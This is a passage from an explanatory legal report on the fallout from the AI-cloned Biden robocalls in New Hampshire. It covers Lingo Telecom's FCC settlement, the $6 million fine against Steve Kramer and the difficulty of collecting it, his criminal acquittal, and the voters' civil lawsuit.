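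The settlement did not require Lingo to detect, label or block AI voices. If Kramer had displayed a number that Lingo had provided, the caller ID would not have falsely linked the calls to the treasurer. But the calls could still have carried the same fake Biden message, with an A-level attestation and in full compliance with the signing procedure.

### Lingo's record since the settlement

No public record appears to show whether Lingo paid the four instalments or filed its compliance reports. Lingo emails its reports and payment notices to the FCC, and the decree does not require anyone to publish them, so the lack of a public record is not evidence of default. If Lingo has kept to the schedule, it finished paying in August 2025 and has now filed three reports. The FCC does not appear to have announced a default, an extension of the plan or a new penalty.

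On 9 April 2025, less than eight months after the settlement, the Anti-Robocall Multistate Litigation Task Force (2025) sent Lingo's chief executive a "second and final notice" about the company's "continued involvement in suspected illegal robocall traffic". The task force, a group of state attorneys general, had helped investigate the Biden calls. Lingo was one of nine companies warned that day. In *Attorney General Kaul Warns 9 Phone Providers Over Robocall Traffic* (Wisconsin Department of Justice, 2025), the state's attorney general said the companies "may be violating" state and federal laws.

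TCPAWorld's *Second and Final Notice Letter* (2025), a post on a telemarketing law blog, put the traffic at nearly 200 million calls and called them "illegal scam robocalls" in its headline. But the task force used the word "suspected", and its letter was a warning, not a finding. Because the letter was a second notice, some of the calls may date from before the settlement.

The operating procedures also require Lingo to obey the FCC's existing know-your-customer rule. If Lingo originated large numbers of illegal robocalls after 19 November 2024 because it had neglected that rule, it also broke the decree, and the FCC could extend the plan. The warning makes it hard to treat the settlement as proof that Lingo had solved its robocall problem, although it does not by itself establish that Lingo broke the decree.

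The accounts of Lingo's owner add little. Lingo Telecom's parent, Lingo Management, belongs to BRC Group Holdings, a financial group called B. Riley Financial until January 2026. The group's 2024 annual report, which Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard* reproduces, lists Lingo among its communications businesses. The note on legal matters in BRC Group Holdings' *Form 8-K* (2026), which restates the 2024 accounts, mentions neither Lingo nor the FCC.

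The omission proves little, because $1 million is small next to the roughly $775 million the group lost that year. If Lingo was paying on time, it still owed $600,000 at the end of 2024. The group reported accrued expenses of $51.7 million, a total that includes unnamed legal settlements, and the debt could easily be part of it.

Lingo has stayed in business. In BRC Group Holdings' *Fourth Quarter 2025 Net Income Available to Common Shareholders of $84.8 Million* (2026), chairman Bryant Riley said the group's communications companies, including Lingo, had "exceeded expectations" and produced strong cash flows. Lingo Telecom's *FL CLEC Data Request Questionnaire* (2026), a routine filing with Florida's utility regulator, shows that the carrier was still reporting to the state in April 2026.

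## Fining Steve Kramer and trying to collect

The FCC had an easier case against Kramer than against Lingo, because he had explained most of the scheme in a recorded interview and never contested the charge. Collecting the $6 million fine is proving harder, because Kramer has said he won't pay it and the Supreme Court held in June 2026 that nobody has to pay an FCC fine until the government has sued for it and won.

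### Proving the case from Kramer's own words

The Truth in Caller ID Act makes it illegal to cause a caller ID service to "knowingly transmit" misleading or inaccurate information with wrongful intent. Read literally, "knowingly" applies to the service. The FCC's rule instead applies it to the person who directly or indirectly causes the false display, and the FCC judged Kramer under that rule.

Kramer's emails left little doubt that he acted knowingly. The day before the calls, he sent Voice Broadcasting a file titled "New Hampshire DEM FEB 2020 Presidential voters" and told the company to play the message both to people who answered and to answering machines. He sent the recording about half an hour later, and on Sunday he supplied the number to display. When investigators asked whether he had provided the former party chair's number, he replied that it "was a deliberate move by me". The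 rule covers indirect causes, so it applied to Kramer even though another company placed the calls.

The number was inaccurate because it belonged to the treasurer's household, not to Kramer. (The federal court that later heard the voters' lawsuit identified the treasurer as Kathleen Sullivan.) The FCC also found the number misleading because its area code and link to the Biden write-in campaign suggested a local caller with a reason to phone Democrats.

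Showing intent took more argument. The FCC started from the traditional definition of fraud in American courts, which requires a false statement, a fact that matters, knowledge that the statement is false, an intent to deceive, and another person's reliance on the statement. The FCC needed only the first four because the Act forbids spoofing "with the intent to defraud". The violation is complete when the call goes out, whether or not anyone believes it, so the FCC did not have to show that the call had kept any New Hampshire voter at home. It had also ruled in robocall cases in 2021 and 2023 that reliance was not required.

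The FCC found that the calls falsely implied that Biden had recorded the message, that a vote in the primary would use up a vote in November, and that people could get off the list by phoning the treasurer. Kramer knew all three claims were false. He had commissioned the voice, he had decades of experience in elections, and the treasurer had no access to his list. The November claim is the most open to dispute, because the recording told people to "save" their vote without saying outright that they would lose it. The other two claims are clear, and the false opt-out instruction concerns the spoofed number itself.

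One piece of the FCC's evidence is weak. The order states that Kramer admitted voters felt "duped", but he made the remark in a television interview more than five weeks after the calls, saying he wanted regulations to protect the people who thought they had been duped. It reflects his later view of the calls' effect and is very little evidence of what he intended when they went out.

The FCC said the calls harmed voters and the treasurer, who received the callbacks. It had already treated that kind of nuisance as a harm in an earlier spoofing case. Kramer told investigators that automated calls always bring a response, and that he used the number because he knew its owner "would blow it up". The callbacks are probably the FCC's strongest evidence of harm, because they don't depend on how anyone reads the script and Kramer said he expected them.

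### From $1,000 a call to $6 million

The FCC used the same $1,000 base as in Lingo's case, then doubled it.

| | Lingo (proposed fine) | Kramer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum per violation | $24,496 | $14,067 |
| Base amount per call | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Increase | None | 100% |
| Calls verified and counted | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | $2 million | $6 million |

The FCC said it increased the penalty because Kramer had acted intentionally, his misconduct was egregious, and it had caused substantial harm. It added that cloning the president's voice to deceive voters warranted a larger penalty "as a matter of justice". The AI voice therefore helped increase the penalty, although the FCC did not need it to prove the violation. The order does not divide the extra $3 million among the reasons, so nobody can tell how much Kramer would have owed if he had used a human impersonator.

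As with Lingo, the FCC counted only the calls its staff had verified. This time it explained that checking every call can take a long time. At $2,000 for each of the 9,581 calls, the fine would have been about $19.2 million. The legal maximum for the verified calls alone was $42.2 million.

Kramer could have argued that he couldn't afford $6 million, but he never contested the notice, and the FCC saw no reason to reduce the amount.

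### Was it a warning about AI?

Kramer defended the calls publicly in a radio interview on 28 February 2024, saying the rules on AI would never have changed without them. He compared himself to someone who slips through airport security to expose its flaws on behalf of a security agency. At his trial the next year, he testified that he had made a New Year's resolution to act on the dangers of AI and had told himself, "This is going to be my one good deed this year."

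Some of the evidence fits this account. Kramer told investigators that he had picked the treasurer partly for the treasurer's media contacts, which suggests he may have wanted the calls to be noticed.

More of the evidence points the other way. Kramer thought the calls were untraceable, and he came forward only after the magician had named him. He also first asked about an AI version of Biden's voice in November 2023, before any New Year's resolution, according to Judge Steven McAuliffe, who drew on the voters' complaint and on facts the other parties had agreed to. But Kramer told investigators that he had asked two or three days before the calls.

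Even if Kramer was sincere, a good motive would not mean he lacked the intent to deceive. His demonstration could work only if the people he called believed the voice was Biden's, so he had to intend to deceive them. His airport comparison also fails, because a security agency sends its own testers and nobody had asked Kramer to test New Hampshire's voters. The FCC treated his explanation as a lack of remorse and counted it against him.

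### Simington's dissent

The commissioners approved the fine 4–1, Inside Towers reported in *FCC Levies $6 Million Fine for Election Interference Deepfake Robocalls*. Simington dissented without a written statement, but he had announced his reason three weeks earlier.

In June 2024, the Supreme Court had ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, could not impose civil penalties for fraud in in-house proceedings, because the accused had a right to a jury. Simington thought the ruling might apply to the FCC. In a case about toy advertisements during a children's programme, he wrote that he was "obligated to dissent" from any fine until the FCC had formally determined the limits of its authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court's Jarkesy Ruling Popping up in FCC Enforcement Actions* (2024). Communications Daily's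 *Simington Vows Dissent From All Cash Forfeitures Post-Jarkesy in Kidvid Fine Opposition* (2024) adds that he wanted the FCC to open a public inquiry into the question.

When Simington later dissented from fines against pirate radio stations and a ham radio operator, his spokesperson referred Radio World to the same statement. That statement very likely explains his vote on Kramer too. He did not dispute the spoofing itself. In *Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington*, on the Lingo notice that May, he had written that the caller ID was "undeniably spoofed" (Simington, 2024).

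### The acquittal in New Hampshire

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer under its election laws. Several county attorneys brought charges, and the courts combined them into one trial in Belknap County, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*. Prosecutors began with 13 felony and 13 misdemeanour charges. At trial he faced 11 counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 of impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to one year. The jury acquitted him of all 22 counts on 13 June 2025.

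Kramer admitted organizing the calls, so his lawyers argued that the laws did not cover them. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reports that this defence depended on the unusual status of the 2024 primary. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had removed New Hampshire from its traditional early place in the calendar. The state voted early anyway, and for a time the committee threatened not to seat the state's delegates. Biden did not campaign there, but he won as a write-in candidate.

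The defence drew two arguments from this. It said that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the party had not sanctioned. It also said that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the recording never gave Biden's name and Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. Ramer wrote that the jurors "apparently agreed". That is a fair guess, but jurors do not give reasons for a not guilty verdict, and some may instead have believed that Kramer meant to give a warning.

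The verdict did not cancel the FCC's fine, which rests on a different law. The New Hampshire jury had to decide whether Kramer had suppressed votes or impersonated a candidate. The spoofing case depends on whether he knowingly made his calls display someone else's number in order to deceive or harm. The treasurer's number was false whether or not Biden was a candidate, and the treasurer would have received just as many calls if the primary had been only a straw poll. The defence's arguments might weaken the FCC's claim that Kramer meant to deprive people of a vote that counted, but they do not affect the rest of its case.

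The standard of proof also differs. A criminal jury must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. In the voters' lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) disregards the acquittal because the criminal case involved different statutes and a higher burden of proof. It also cites an appeals court's view that evidence of an acquittal is generally inadmissible in a civil case about the same incident. If the government sues Kramer for the $6 million, the jury may therefore not hear about the acquittal.

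### Why Kramer does not yet have to pay

When the FCC imposed the fine, its chairwoman, Rosenworcel, wrote, "We will find you and you will pay." The order gave Kramer 30 days from 30 September 2024 to pay. After his acquittal he told the Associated Press that he would not pay, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that he was still refusing.

The FCC cannot seize Kramer's money or garnish his wages. It can refer an unpaid fine to the Justice Department, which may sue in federal district court. The Supreme Court examined this arrangement in *FCC v. AT&T*, decided on 4 June 2026. The case began with fines of almost $200 million against four mobile carriers for failing to protect customers' location data. The carriers paid and then appealed, arguing that under *Jarkesy* the FCC had violated their right to a jury. Appeals courts disagreed, and the Supreme Court took up the cases of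 AT&T and Verizon.

The Court ruled eight to one for the FCC, but its reasoning makes the agency's fines look much weaker. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Constitution requires a jury to be available before anyone finally determines a person's legal obligations, and an FCC forfeiture order does not finally determine them. An unpaid fine accrues no interest, and refusing to pay brings no penalty. The FCC may not hold an unpaid order against someone in its other proceedings unless a court has ordered payment. The order's only legal effect is to let the Justice Department sue. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the Court compared the order to the letter that some workers need before they can bring a discrimination claim.

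If the Department does sue, the court hears the case from the beginning. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026) notes that some lower courts had let defendants in such suits contest only the facts and made them accept the FCC's reading of the law. The Supreme Court ruled that defendants may contest both. If the Department never sues, Chief Justice Roberts reasoned, the right to a jury does not apply, because nobody has made the accused pay. The Congressional Research Service reports that Justice Thomas, who dissented, agreed with the majority about the jury right, although Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026) presents his dissent as a rejection of the FCC's process. He objected that the carriers had paid in the honest belief that they had to, and he would have given them their money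 back.

The ruling means that Kramer could lawfully ignore the fine. Doing so was also easier for him than for most companies. The carriers told the Court that no carrier wants to defy its main regulator, and Lingo, which depends on FCC authorizations, chose to settle. A political consultant has less need of the FCC's goodwill. Kramer also kept his defences when he ignored the notice, since a defendant in a collection suit can raise arguments and evidence that the FCC never saw. He could even contest the FCC's reading of "knowingly".

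Kramer would still have a hard time in court. The FCC's conclusions would carry no special weight, but the government could presumably show the jury the emails and the recorded interview, which cover nearly every element of the violation.

The Justice Department has five years from the date of the order, until late September 2029, to sue Kramer for the fine. It does not appear to have done so. Published accounts of his case mention no suit, but the latest date from December 2025, and the Department could have filed one since. It can decide that the case isn't worth its lawyers' time, and much may depend on whether Kramer has anything like $6 million, which is not known from the public record.

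### The voters' lawsuit

The League of Women Voters, a civic group that encourages people to vote, sued in March 2024 together with its New Hampshire branch and three voters who had received the call at home. The defendants were Kramer, Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting. The lawsuit relied on the Voting Rights Act, which forbids attempts to intimidate, threaten or coerce voters, on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, and on two New Hampshire laws about political calls. One requires recorded messages to identify who is behind them. The other forbids misrepresenting where a campaign call comes from, including through false caller ID.

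The plaintiffs' case against Lingo relied on the FCC's notice and the company's own late figure of 13,235 calls. Lingo answered in June 2024 that it was a victim of the scheme, not a participant, according to Law360's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire et al v. Kramer*. It also argued that private citizens cannot sue under that part of the Voting Rights Act, but the Justice Department filed a statement saying they can.

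After settling with the FCC, Lingo told the court that the consent decree made an early injunction against it unnecessary. The League of Women Voters' *Plaintiffs' Response to Notice of Settlement* (2024) rejected this. According to the League, the court later denied the injunction because it found that the plaintiffs faced no irreparable harm without it and that their request was not specific enough.

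Lingo left the case on 26 March 2025. The League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal With Prejudice* (2025) bars the plaintiffs from bringing the same claims against Lingo again, and each side paid its own costs. Free Speech For People, a legal advocacy group that represented the plaintiffs, says two settlement agreements resolved the claims against the three companies. One of the agreements presumably covers Lingo, but the stipulation doesn't include the terms. The court never decided whether a carrier that wrongly vouches for a number is liable to the voters who get the calls.

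On the same day, McAuliffe refused to dismiss the claims against Life and Voice Broadcasting. The companies had pointed out that all three voters recognized the call as fake and voted anyway. McAuliffe replied that the Voting Rights Act covers attempts to suppress votes, even "clumsy and unsuccessful" ones. He read "save your vote" as a threat that people who voted in the primary would lose or weaken their vote in November. The companies also said they had not known the message's purpose, which was hard to reconcile with the allegation that Voice Broadcasting had suggested adding the opt-out line. McAuliffe ruled only on whether the allegations, if true, could support a case.

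Life and Voice Broadcasting settled that May. They acknowledge in the *Consent Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) that the robocall had the potential to intimidate voters, and they promise to add new checks but not to pay any money. Clients must sign a document for each number they want to display, and software must confirm that the document on file came from the same client. An employee listens to the recording before any calls go out. If the employee finds a spoofed number or an intimidating message, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund, refuse the client in future and alert the authorities.

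These checks apply more directly to a client like Kramer than anything in Lingo's compliance plan, because he dealt with Voice Broadcasting himself. The signed document has the same weakness as the form Life gave Lingo in 2021, since a client willing to spoof a number may also be willing to lie about it. The employee listening for deceptive messages is a better safeguard, because that person would have heard what sounded like the president telling Democrats not to vote two days before a primary.

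Kramer never appeared in court. In October 2025 a magistrate judge, Talesha Saint-Marc, recommended judgment against him on all four claims, and McAuliffe approved her report without objection on 20 November. Each of the three voters was entitled to $500 under the federal telephone law and $1,000 under each of the two state laws. Saint-Marc tripled each voter's $2,500 to $7,500, for a total of $22,500, because Kramer had acted knowingly. She relied on the FCC's findings as evidence of that, though they would carry no special weight in a suit to collect the FCC's own fine.

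She rejected a general order to obey the relevant laws as too vague and wrote a permanent, nationwide injunction with specific bans. Kramer may not run deceptive robocall campaigns that intimidate voters, omit who is behind a recorded political message and who paid for it, or misrepresent where a campaign call comes from. He also may not use automatic dialling for election calls that play a convincing recording of someone saying something they never said, unless that person has agreed. That ban would cover Kramer's fake Biden, but it does not mention AI and applies equally to a skilfully edited recording. A separate ban on false caller ID in election calls goes further than the Truth in Caller ID Act because it does not require intent to defraud or harm.

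In a League of Women Voters statement, Caren Short, the group's director of legal and research, called the decision a "critical precedent" against the use of AI as a weapon in elections. That is too strong, because Kramer lost by default and the court took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true without testing them at a trial. Saint-Marc also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidation, and other courts have split on that question. McAuliffe's March ruling, in which he answered opposing arguments, will probably be more useful to future plaintiffs.

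The $22,500 judgment is much smaller than the FCC's fine, but Kramer is legally required to pay it, with interest. Insurance Journal reported in December 2025 that he planned to defy it. Courtney Hostetler of Free Speech For People said the plaintiffs would explore further action if he did not pay.
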